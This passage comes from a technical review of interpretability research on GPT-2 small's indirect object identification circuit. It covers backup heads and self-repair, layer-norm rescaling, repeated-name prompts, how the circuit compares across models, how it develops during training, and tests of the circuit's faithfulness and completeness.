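*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives the example of head 10.6, which already places 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. Removing the name movers triples this contribution to 0.21, which is still small.

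The regular name mover 10.0 also behaves a little like a backup head. Makelov and colleagues found that its query makes it attend less to "Mary" once 9.6 and 9.9 have written her name. Regular and backup name movers therefore differ partly in degree.

It is less clear what in the name movers' output keeps the backup heads' contributions small. The relevant information must largely lie in directions other than the unembedding vector of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the output along this vector from the input to the later heads' queries, the contributions of most backup heads hardly changed. Adding more of this part didn't reliably lower their attention to "Mary" either, although the full output of head 9.9 does lower it.

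Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers by replacing their outputs with averages, which still contain the information that a head is writing a name, but not which name. If the backup heads depended only on a general signal that some name had been copied, much of that signal should have survived the knockout. The backup heads still responded, which suggests that they depend on information about the particular name.

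Backup heads in other models may not read this information directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies heads that retrieve information from earlier in a text. As the first ten of these heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero. A second experiment removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the direct inputs to selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads responded, but the backup heads' average contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. These backup heads seem to depend on some other change that full removal causes, perhaps in components between them and the retrieval heads.

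### Did dropout cause it?

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Relying too heavily on any one component would hurt performance under dropout, so training would favor substitutes.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. When they intervened on middle layers, later components made up for about 70% of the lost logit on average.

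This shows that self-repair can develop without dropout. McGrath and colleagues say it disproves the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have made self-repair stronger in GPT-2 small. Comparing two versions of GPT-2 small, one trained with dropout and one without, would show whether it did. The copy-suppression part of the repair can also develop without dropout, since McDougall and colleagues found it in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

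If dropout isn't necessary, it is odd that a model would develop backups for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might sometimes break a component by accident, a kind of "natural dropout" that would make backups useful during training. This conjecture isn't needed to explain copy suppression, which improves predictions in the undamaged model and produces repair as a side effect.

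### Rescaling by the final layer norm

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP changing what it does. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Heads that predict the right token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

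If $S$ is the original scaling factor and $S'$ is the factor after the removal, and no other component changes, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the repair. One test covered a single head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where that head had the largest direct effect. $S/S'$ was above 1 on 98.75% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with an average.

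Rescaling makes up for an estimated 30% or so of a head's direct effect across many layers and models. This estimate is rough, and was calculated with each token's value capped between 0 and 100%. It can't be added to the 39% for copy suppression, because the 30% is a share of a head's direct effect on general text, while the 39% is a share of the total compensation on IOI prompts.

Rescaling probably contributes little to the IOI result. It multiplies both names' logits by the same factor, so it can only enlarge a remaining preference for "Mary". At the ratio of 1.02 that Rushing and Nanda use as an example, rescaling adds only 0.07 to a final logit difference of 3.4. The ratio may be larger when three heads are missing, but it would have to be far larger to replace most of what they contributed.

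Rushing and Nanda also found repair in the MLPs. Some neurons normally suppress a prediction, and they suppress it less when the head that supports it is missing. This resembles copy suppression, but different neurons are responsible on different prompts. The total amount that later components restored for the same head also varied greatly, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed.

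### Do these heads act as backups in normal use?

A knockout can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting consequence of this, as the rescaling seems to be. The knockout alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small has heads whose purpose is to stand in for others.

Rushing and Nanda report that some backup heads move names on more general text without any intervention. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads began to move names. The backup heads therefore seem able to move names much as the name movers do, but to do so less on IOI prompts because the name movers, which are mostly in earlier layers, have already moved the name.

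Rushing and Nanda connect this with the iterative inference hypothesis, according to which each layer refines a draft of the prediction. Several heads can then perform the same task, with a later head performing it only if earlier ones haven't. In GPT-2 medium, they found a head that contributes less when they add its output to its input, as if it detected that the task was already done. They also note evidence that the hypothesis doesn't apply generally. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, and the S-inhibition heads are part of a circuit whose steps can't easily be repeated in later layers.

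In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied undamaged models and found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, which they suggest may be due to dropout. They compared the combined output of whole layers, so the result doesn't rule out a response by individual heads such as 10.7.

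Ordinary IOI prompts could provide a more direct test, because the name movers write "Mary" more strongly on some prompts than on others. If the backup heads normally compensate, they should write "Mary" more strongly where the name movers write it less. The comparison would have to hold the S-inhibition signal fixed, since a weak signal could make both groups write "Mary" less strongly.

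## Do the heads keep their roles in other sentences and other models?

The three-step algorithm drops any repeated name, so it gives no answer when both names occur twice. Such sentences are a good test of how far Wang and colleagues' account holds.

### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues tested whether their knowledge of the circuit would help them write sentences that confuse GPT-2 small. Between the clause that introduces John and Mary and the clause about the gift, they inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The natural answer is still "Mary". As a control, they inserted the same sentences about John instead, so that he appears three times and Mary once.

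| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of IO | S preferred to IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI prompts | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| With an extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| With an extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not hurt performance. Repeating "Mary" reduces the model's logit difference by about two thirds, but the model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than the other name in more than three quarters of the prompts.

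The S-inhibition heads offer a partial explanation, since here they attend to the second "Mary" (IO2) as well as the second "John" (S2). The earlier heads presumably write the same kind of warning at both places, so the S-inhibition heads copy two messages to "to", one against each name. If the messages are equally strong per unit of attention, the formula for the position and token signals gives a rough estimate:

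$$\text{logit difference} \approx 0.28 + 3.30\;\frac{A_{\text{END},\,\text{S2}} - A_{\text{END},\,\text{IO2}}}{0.51}$$

Here 3.30 is the combined size of the two signals, 0.28 is the constant from the six-sentence experiment, and 0.51 is the heads' usual attention to S2. A logit difference of 1.23 requires a gap in attention of about 0.15, for instance 0.33 on the second "John" and 0.18 on the second "Mary". This calculation doesn't appear in the paper, and it assumes that everything after the S-inhibition heads works as usual. It shows that a moderate preference for the second "John" is enough for the model to get most of these prompts right.

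The damage is far smaller when the second "Mary" is part of a place name. Across 128 pairs of sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 95.4% of the sentences with "Cedar Park" and 94.5% of those with "Mary Park", a difference of about one sentence. The S-inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". One head's attention didn't shift at all, and two others shifted some attention to the place name but still attended clearly more to "John".

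Distance can't explain why the two results differ so much. In the published examples, the repeated "Mary" is closer to the end of the text in the park version, where it has less effect.

A more likely cause is the name's role in the sentence. In "Mary had a good day", "Mary" opens a sentence as its subject, much as the second "John" does, while in "went to Mary Park" it follows "to". The residual stream at "Mary" can contain information about the words before it, but not about "Park", which comes later, so the keys that the S-inhibition heads match could differ between the two uses. If so, these heads respond mainly to repeated names where a subject usually stands, rather than to repeated names in general. The two sets of prompts also differ in their templates and controls, so a proper test would put both kinds of repetition into the same templates.

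The park sentences also shifted the attention of the negative name movers much more than that of the name movers. Copy suppression would explain this, because "Mary" in "Mary Park" is an earlier occurrence of the predicted word, regardless of its role in the sentence.

### The same heads with more inputs

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit on two variants of the task, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the indirect object appears two or three times. The circuits they found contained all 26 of the original heads and no new ones. They differed from the original only in having 10 or 20 more connections into those heads.

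Nainani and colleagues also ran the original circuit on the new prompts with everything outside it knocked out. The circuit did well, even though the algorithm it is thought to implement should fail on these prompts. They call the reason "S2 hacking", which turns out to be a by-product of the knockout.

The definition of the circuit suggests how this happens. It includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at S2, so the knockout removes their signal at the second "Mary". The isolated circuit then receives only the signal that "John" is repeated, so it processes the prompt much like an ordinary IOI prompt. Its success is therefore poor evidence about how the complete model handles two repeated names.

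Head 8.6 split its attention between the two repeated names, while 7.3 and 7.9 kept attending to S2. Together with the park sentences, this suggests that the four S-inhibition heads differ in what they attend to, even though they seem nearly interchangeable on ordinary IOI prompts. Because several heads still attend to S2, the signal suppressing "John" can outweigh the one suppressing "Mary".

The circuit still uses the same heads on these prompts, but "remove all repeated names" is too simple a description of what they do, because they favour some repeated names over others.

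### How good is GPT-2 small at the task?

Published success rates for GPT-2 small range from 99.3% to 13%, partly because researchers count different things as success.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested the model on 300 prompts from four templates. The first word it generated was the indirect object 79.7% of the time. They describe this as in line with Wang and colleagues, but the 99.3% in the 2022 paper is how often the model rated the indirect object as more likely than the other name.

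Most of the failures occurred in prompts where the gift was "the keys". Of those 45 prompts, 42 failed, compared with 19 of the other 255. Over five random versions of the prompt set, the failure rate with keys stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a sparse autoencoder feature, labelled as concerning cryptographic keys, that was active on most of the failed prompts. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the keys prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so it doesn't seem to cause the failures, although they first suspected that it interfered with the circuit. The failures may instead occur because "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house". The model could answer "the" and still give "Mary" a much higher logit than "John", in which case the circuit would have worked even though the prompt was scored as a failure. Comparing the two names' logits on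 these 45 prompts would show whether this happens.

A different scoring rule can't explain the lowest figures. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small preferred IO to S on only 57% of prompts and ranked IO first among all words on 13%. Xu concludes that the model doesn't solve IOI. But Xu's prompts follow the pattern of the Mary and John sentence and are almost identical to one of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates.

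The 57% seems more likely to come from a problem in preparing the prompts than from a real failure. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models in the study, but GPT-2 uses a different tokenizer. The printed template also ends with a space, which can disrupt a model whose name tokens begin with a space, although the larger models did well on what appears to be the same text. Neither point is conclusive, but the 57% is too isolated to count against the 2022 result.

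### A larger GPT-2 and a different task

Other models needn't solve the task the same way. A one-layer model with two attention heads, trained from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI, can answer perfectly, so the task alone doesn't require the seven classes of heads. If other language models also have them, the reason must be what those models learn from ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues first looked at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but some of these attended to neither IO nor S, so they expected more complicated behaviour. In a 2023 study, Merullo and colleagues traced the full circuit and found heads in all the roles described for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 of their prompts. The clearest difference from GPT-2 small was that negative head 19.1 helps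 with the task.

They then asked whether the same heads would take part in the task with three coloured objects and no people. A worked example at the start of each prompt made GPT-2 medium always name one of the three colours, but the model chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching showed that the two circuits were very similar. Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads that mattered most at each stage of either task. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 belonged to both circuits. In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list, and the mover heads that copy the colour are largely the same ones that copy names in IOI.

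The colour circuit differs in its middle heads, where it uses three "content gatherer" heads instead of three inhibition heads and head 19.1. The content gatherers attend to the object in the question and the word "color". They steer the mover heads toward the word to copy, whereas the inhibition heads in IOI steer them away from the word to avoid. Blocking attention to those words in the question reduced accuracy to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give.

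The inhibition heads are still active on the colour task. They attend to all three colour words about equally, although none of the three stands out as a repetition. Patching out their output raised the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so they slightly hurt the model's performance. In GPT-2 medium, then, these heads respond to more than repeated words, and the name "S-inhibition heads" describes their effect on one task.

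Merullo and colleagues tested whether the missing step caused the errors. When they made the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, compared with 78.1% when they changed 19.1 alone. The mover heads responded as the IOI circuit predicts. The intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so it isn't a practical way to improve the model. But it is strong evidence that the link from inhibition heads to mover heads is reusable, because the link works on colours once the inhibition heads attend to the right tokens.

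The 78% overlap is weaker evidence. It depends on the 2% cut-off, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Some of the shared heads, such as the induction heads, would probably also appear in the circuits for many tasks that involve repeated words.

### Which heads count as S-inhibition heads?

Researchers don't always use the 2022 labels in the same way when they apply them to heads outside the GPT-2 family. In the 2022 account, an S-inhibition head works by changing the name movers' queries. A different head could help just as much with the task by attending to the second "John" and lowering the logit of "John" directly, without the name movers. Both kinds attend to the same token, and removing either lowers the logit difference, so telling them apart requires testing what happens to the name movers.

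*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) includes such a test. The study followed several circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues used the 2022 test for position and token signals, and also required that a candidate head affect how much the name movers attend to the indirect object. At each of three levels of the circuit, they measured how much of the total effect came from heads they could classify, so a model that solved the task with unfamiliar kinds of heads would have scored low.

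They found that the broad algorithm and its roles persisted through training and across model sizes, even when different heads came to fill the roles. They conclude that an analysis of a small, fully trained model can still apply after more training and at a larger scale. This is the best evidence that the division of labour is more than an accident of GPT-2 small. But the evidence is only about roles, and it is coarse, because a head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, while the name movers in GPT-2 small score above 95%.

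In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues found one inhibition head, 6.6, in Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. This head acts on mover head 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, the inhibition head communicates mainly through a single component, here 6.6.2. An induction head, 4.11, connects strongly to that component by value composition. Both models therefore have a chain from induction head to inhibition head to mover head.

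*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gives Pythia-160M's head 6.6 the same role, and adds 7.2 and 7.9 as S-inhibition heads. But it classes 9.5 as a copy-suppression head that works against the right answer, and lists 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 as the name movers. Both descriptions of 9.5 could be partly right, since name movers and negative heads attend to names in much the same way. Measuring what 9.5 writes when it attends to a name would show which label fits.

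The same list has a separate class for head 8.9, which lowers the logit of the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin selected 8.9 as the main suppressing head in Pythia-160M because replacing its output with an average did more damage than doing the same to any other head. In the fully trained model, 8.9 gives 0.93 of its attention to the second "John", and its output points strongly against the logit of "John". Replacing it lowers the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

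At least on this evidence, head 8.9 is not an S-inhibition head by the 2022 definition. It resembles head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium. It might also influence later name movers through their queries, but measuring its direct contribution to a logit can't show that. Pythia-160M therefore seems to act on the repetition in two ways, by changing the name movers' attention and by writing directly to the output. The second plays little part in the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues describe.

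### Three models with three different weak points

Xu's study of larger models gives the least support for the claim that models share a circuit. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that activates about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts.

Xu identified candidate heads by their attention alone. For instance, a head counted as an S-inhibition head if, at the end of the sentence, it gave one mention of the subject at least a tenth of its attention and at least twice as much as it gave IO. Xu then replaced the output of each group of heads with an average. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts on which the right name ranked first among all words.

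| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover (top five) | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition (top five) | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Share ranked first before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |

The class whose removal does the most damage differs from model to model. Xu repeated the S-inhibition and name mover tests with random heads from the same layers, ten times for each class. Removing random heads instead of the S-inhibition heads lost Pythia 4 points and OLMo 7 on average, so the 33 and 32 points they lost without the S-inhibition heads are unlikely to be chance. Removing random heads instead of the name movers lost OLMo 10 points on average, more than half of the 17 it lost without the name movers.

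Xu concludes that the three models implement the task differently. The results may overstate the difference, because ranking first depends on more than the choice between the two names. In OLMoE, some other word outranked both names on about 41% of prompts before any intervention, so the gain of 26 points could come from those other words ranking lower. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE hardly changed how often the right name came first, but it cut the logit difference, the usual IOI measure, from 3.95 to 0.95, so by that measure these heads matter a great deal in OLMoE too.

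The name mover result for Pythia 1B may also have another explanation. Selecting heads by their attention to IO doesn't separate those that raise the logit of "Mary" from those that lower it. In GPT-2 small, this method could easily select the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 along with the name movers. Removing such a mixture might help the model, and backup heads could make up for part of the loss. When Xu removed the name mover and S-inhibition groups together, Pythia 1B's logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47. So the two groups matter in combination, even though removing the name mover group alone seemed to do no harm.

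The S-inhibition screen has a similar weakness. Xu describes the selected heads in OLMo as lowering the subject's logit, which is direct suppression. But a head that attends to the subject could be doing that, using the 2022 mechanism, or even copying the subject's name. The screen may also miss heads that matter. In Pythia 1B, the strongest suppressing head that Dahiya and Blondin found, 11.0, is not among Xu's top five, although it gives the second "John" 0.53 of its attention, more than any of those five do. The omission could be due to different prompts, or 11.0 might give IO too much attention to pass the filter.

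These results show that the relative importance of the classes varies between models. Testing whether the mechanism also varies would require patching the routes from the selected heads into the name movers' queries, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small.

### Copying first, suppression later

The roles don't all appear at the same time in training. Dahiya and Blondin found Pythia's early preference for the repeated name in all three of their main models, and in nine more training runs of Pythia-160M that varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Meanwhile the model got better at predicting text in general, and its average loss on a fixed sample fell from 3.73 after 1,000 training steps to 2.68 after 10,000.

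At the low point, Pythia-160M favored the repeated name over the right one, giving them average probabilities of 2.4% and 1.2%. But on nearly 99% of prompts, its most likely word was neither name.

*Detection Without Suppression* (2026) tested whether the model fails because it doesn't detect the repetition, by training linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations) on the residual stream at the second "John". During the bad phase, a probe classified the name as repeated or not with 99% accuracy, while the model chose the right name only 41% of the time.

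The probe's high accuracy doesn't show that duplicate-token heads had formed, or that any later head could use what the probe found, because a probe on a model with random weights also reached about 89%. Untrained attention heads still mix information from earlier tokens into each position, and that mixture seems to contain some evidence of the repetition.

Interventions at the second "John" give better evidence. Over a few early layers of Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at that position with the stream from a sentence that has a new name there. At the low point, this raised the logit difference by 0.95, so the original position was harming the answer. In the fully trained model, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.12, so the position had become essential to the answer.

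A random vector of the same length had almost exactly the same effects, 0.92 and −4.13, so the effects came from losing the original information, not from the new name in the replacement. But the stream at that position contains the name "John" as well as any sign of repetition, and the experiment doesn't show which loss caused the early harm.

One experiment replaced the values that a fixed set of heads read at the first "John" with the values they would have computed for another name, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The heads' contribution then moved away from "John" and towards the other name. These early heads copy a name, much as the name movers do later, but no signal directs them away from the wrong one.

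Suppression develops later, but quickly. A thousand steps after the low point, head 8.9 already gave the second "John" 0.85 of its attention. This order might be necessary, since suppression is of little use before the model copies names, or it might come from the training data. Dahiya and Blondin do not settle which.

The two studies are probably not independent evidence. *Detection Without Suppression* reports changes of 0.94 and −4.13 for what appears to be the same replacement in Pythia-160M, and Dahiya and Blondin cite their own earlier workshop paper on the change of sign. *Detection Without Suppression* also reports that "S-inhibition heads" contribute 10.8 times as much to the final logit difference as name movers do. That would be surprising for heads that act only through the name movers, but not for a head like 8.9, which directly lowers the wrong name's logit. The training results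 are therefore evidence about when direct suppression develops, and only indirect evidence about the heads that redirect attention in GPT-2 small.

The closest evidence for GPT-2 comes from two models in the GPT-2 family that Stanford researchers trained separately and saved at many stages. Dahiya and Blondin took the versions saved after 1,500 training steps and replaced the output of the first MLP with its output on a prompt without a repetition. This raised the logit difference by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other. Replacing the output of the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. By the end of training, the MLP replacement lowered the logit difference by more than 4 in both models, and the head replacement lowered it by 1.93 and 1.51. In both models the MLP replacement had a large effect earlier in training than the head replacement did, but a different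 head took on the suppressing role in each.

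## Are whole heads the right units, and do these 26 suffice?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56) with the remaining 26 heads. They call this test faithfulness. The MLPs stayed on throughout, so the score isn't due to the 26 heads alone.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness without having all the right parts. Faithfulness compares the circuit's average score with the full model's, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A circuit of only 13 heads, without the negative heads, the backup heads and the three fuzzy heads, comes within 0.1 of the full model, which is closer than the 26 heads get. Leaving out the negative heads raises its average score, and leaving out useful heads lowers it by about the same amount.

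### Damaging the circuit and the model in the same way

Suppose a model contains two identical chains of heads, and either chain is enough to do the task. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. If we remove that chain, however, the circuit fails and the model carries on with the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For any set of heads $K$ from the circuit, they calculated an incompleteness score:

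$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $K$ is the set of heads removed from both. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the score should be small for every $K$.

The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tested only a sample. Ten random sets gave small scores, and so did removing one whole class at a time. These scores are small only in relative terms. Removing all three name movers leaves a logit difference of about 3.4 in the full model and between 2.1 and 2.6 in the isolated circuit, depending on which published baseline is used, so the gap is roughly 0.8 to 1.3.

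A greedy search found much larger gaps between the circuit and the model. It built up a set one head at a time, choosing each from ten random candidates. The largest incompleteness score was 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference and almost all of the intact circuit's. The gap would be that large if, for example, the circuit lost its whole preference for "Mary" while the model kept most of its own.

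One of the sets found this way contains heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7. The first three belong to the route through "went". Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are the previous-token heads, and 5.5 is one of the induction heads that depend on them. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover at the other end of the circuit. If the classes were self-contained steps, removing this set should make both the circuit and the model lose most of one route to the second "John" and gain a little from losing 10.7. Removing all the previous-token heads, or all the induction heads, causes no large gap between the circuit and the model, yet the search found this mixture from three classes.

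The gap must come from something the isolated circuit lacks, which could be one of the other 118 heads or one of the 26 acting at a different position in the sentence. How much the missing part matters depends on which combination of heads from different classes is removed. The seven class labels don't predict this, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets of removed heads.

The search looked for bad cases, so 3.09 is weak evidence about a typical removal. It may not be the worst case either. According to the text, the search maximised the incompleteness score, but the published pseudocode adds whichever head most changes the circuit's own score. If the pseudocode is accurate, a search that directly maximised the incompleteness score might find a higher one.

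The 13-head circuit did clearly worse than the 26-head circuit on random sets and whole classes, but both did about equally badly on the greedy sets. So the extra heads make the account more complete in ordinary cases but not in the hardest ones. Each of the 26 does make some difference. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing that head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

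### What the MLPs might be doing

The MLPs are the largest part of the model that the circuit leaves out. Knocking out the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out the other eleven together lowers it to −1.1, although knocking out any one of them alone has little effect.

Later components seem to read a token's identity mainly from the first MLP's output. This would explain the first result, since the knockout removes much of the information about who is in the sentence.

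The later MLPs are harder to explain. They may share a function that any ten of them can perform, or each may make a small contribution of its own. If the model had only lost the information about the names, the logit difference should be near zero, but it is −1.1, which favours "John". A head that copies names without inhibition would favour "John" because that name appears twice. So the copying may partly survive this knockout while the inhibition of "John" does not. Knocking out the later MLPs only at the second "John", and then only at "to", would help test this.

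The MLPs also complicate the links between heads. In path patching, the MLPs between the sending head and the receiver recompute their outputs, so a "direct" link from a duplicate-token head in layer 3 to an S-inhibition head in layer 8 can pass through several MLPs, any of which might change the format of the signal. At least part of the later message from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers needs no such change, because removing directions that the name movers read straight from the S-inhibition heads weakens the preference for "Mary". There is no comparable account of what happens to the position signal between the early heads and layers 7 and 8.

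Features don't automatically close this gap. Kissane and colleagues built a tool that traces an attention feature back through earlier attention layers, but not through MLPs. Attention is linear when the attention patterns and layer normalisation are held fixed, so each earlier contribution has a definite share of the result. An MLP's activation function is nonlinear, so the separate effects of the contributions don't generally sum to its output.

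### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. They counted every head as polysemantic except the 14 whose top features were all closely related.

They checked one case without the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2, a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and also predicts the string of characters after "pic.twitter.com/". They made a synthetic dataset for each task and removed the layer 10 heads one at a time. Removing 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss in both cases.

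The number of roles here depends on how broadly one describes them. Copying a digit and copying a name could both count as copying from the context, but completing a web address is harder to fit under that description. The 90% estimate has the same weakness, since ten features that look unrelated might share a pattern that a person misses. An autoencoder can also learn misleading features.

A single signal can also be spread over several heads. Kissane and colleagues allowed for this by training each autoencoder on the combined output of all 12 heads in a layer. The direction of feature $i$ then consists of 12 pieces, one for each head, and head $k$'s share of the feature is

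$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

A head's share of a feature is 1 if it alone writes the feature and 1/12 if all 12 heads write it equally. Each head's top ten features are those in which it has the highest share, so the survey tends to miss features that many heads write together. For example, several S-inhibition heads together write the position signal on IOI prompts.

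The 2022 labels can still be right, because a head can have many jobs across all text and still do the same thing in every IOI prompt, where there are no web addresses to complete. "Backup name mover" then describes only 10.2's role in the circuit. Some heads may even have one main role across all text. McDougall and colleagues claim this for 10.7, with copy suppression as its role, but 10.7 is an unusually clear case, and the claim doesn't carry over to the other 25 heads.

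Even within the task, one head can combine several operations. In name mover 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues found separate directions that distinguish names from actions, favour first mentions and pick out the first token. The first two plausibly help the head to find a name worth copying, so they look more like parts of one job than separate jobs. We can treat 9.6 as a single unit when predicting what happens if it is removed, but we need its separate directions to explain why it attends to "Mary".

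### A model that needs only two heads

If the task is as simple as the three-step algorithm suggests, 26 heads seem like a lot. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must give the other name. There are only six names, and the models have no MLPs or layer normalisation.

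With one layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads it was always right. The output of the first head pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the output of the second mostly along their difference:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

The actual split was less clean, because the second head's output also pointed partly towards the sum.

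The fixed format makes this version much easier than the original task. The repeated name is always in the same place, so a model could add the first two names and subtract the third to get the right answer, without checking whether any names match. GPT-2 small can't use this shortcut, because the second "John" can come at different distances from the first and the same heads have to work on other text. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible inputs, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a case it had not seen.

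Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be overly complex because those models have to perform many tasks at once. This is plausible and fits the evidence that most heads have several roles, but the experiment didn't vary the number of tasks. Training the same small model on IOI together with other tasks, or on sentences of varying length, would show when extra heads become useful. Some of the 26 heads are also backups or perform copy suppression, and neither role is necessary for getting the answer right.

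Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, from its values by about 93%, and from its keys by about 27%. So when a second layer was available, training produced a solution closer to GPT-2 small's. The first head directs the second, mainly through the second head's queries, much as the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers.

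### Smaller units and larger groups

Most of the recent attempts to revise the circuit split its heads into smaller parts but keep their broad roles. Ahmad and colleagues trained their mask to keep as few directions as possible across all the heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small while preserving the model's predictions. On IOI prompts, the model reached an accuracy of 0.70 with about 9% of the directions, compared with 0.79 for the full model, and the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.21.

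The name mover, backup and S-inhibition heads kept high weights on several directions, while components outside the known circuits had weights near zero. The mask was trained only to reproduce the model's output, so this is useful evidence that these heads matter. But it is still a test of faithfulness, with the same limitation as the 87%. A mask that preserves the output of an undamaged model can leave out directions that matter only after other parts are removed.

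The weight components of Cao and colleagues also split heads and keep the classes. Their method learned the components without circuit labels, but they then looked inside heads whose roles were already known, so the analysis was unlikely to show that a class should not exist. Their main test of the components' interpretability was also on a different part of GPT-2 small, the input matrix of the first MLP. In that test, a language model picked the odd one out of five text examples 68% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

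Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit in the middle reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The method ranks the units by their estimated effect on a task, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and replaces the rest with their averages. Across tasks that include IOI, it reached the same levels of performance as the comparison methods with fewer active connections. A smaller circuit doesn't by itself show whether duplicate-token heads and induction heads do different things.

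*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) comes close to treating the duplicate-token heads and induction heads as one class. It divides the residual stream into subspaces and tests them at key places in the IOI circuit. It avoids the point just after the duplicate-token heads because the induction heads add similar information later. In the residual stream, both classes therefore seem to contribute to the same message. But the study takes its description of that message from the 2022 paper, so its tests can't independently confirm that paper's account.

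*The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups whole heads by their weights alone. One community cuts across the circuit's seven classes by joining induction heads with two of the three name movers. Removing this community reduced the model's ability to copy from the context by 94.7%, so the group matters for copying in general. But in an IOI prompt, the induction heads point to the first "John" and the name movers copy "Mary", and merging the two classes would hide that difference. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs are aligned either more or less closely than chance would predict. With so many unusual pairings, a shared community is weak evidence that its members work together on this task.
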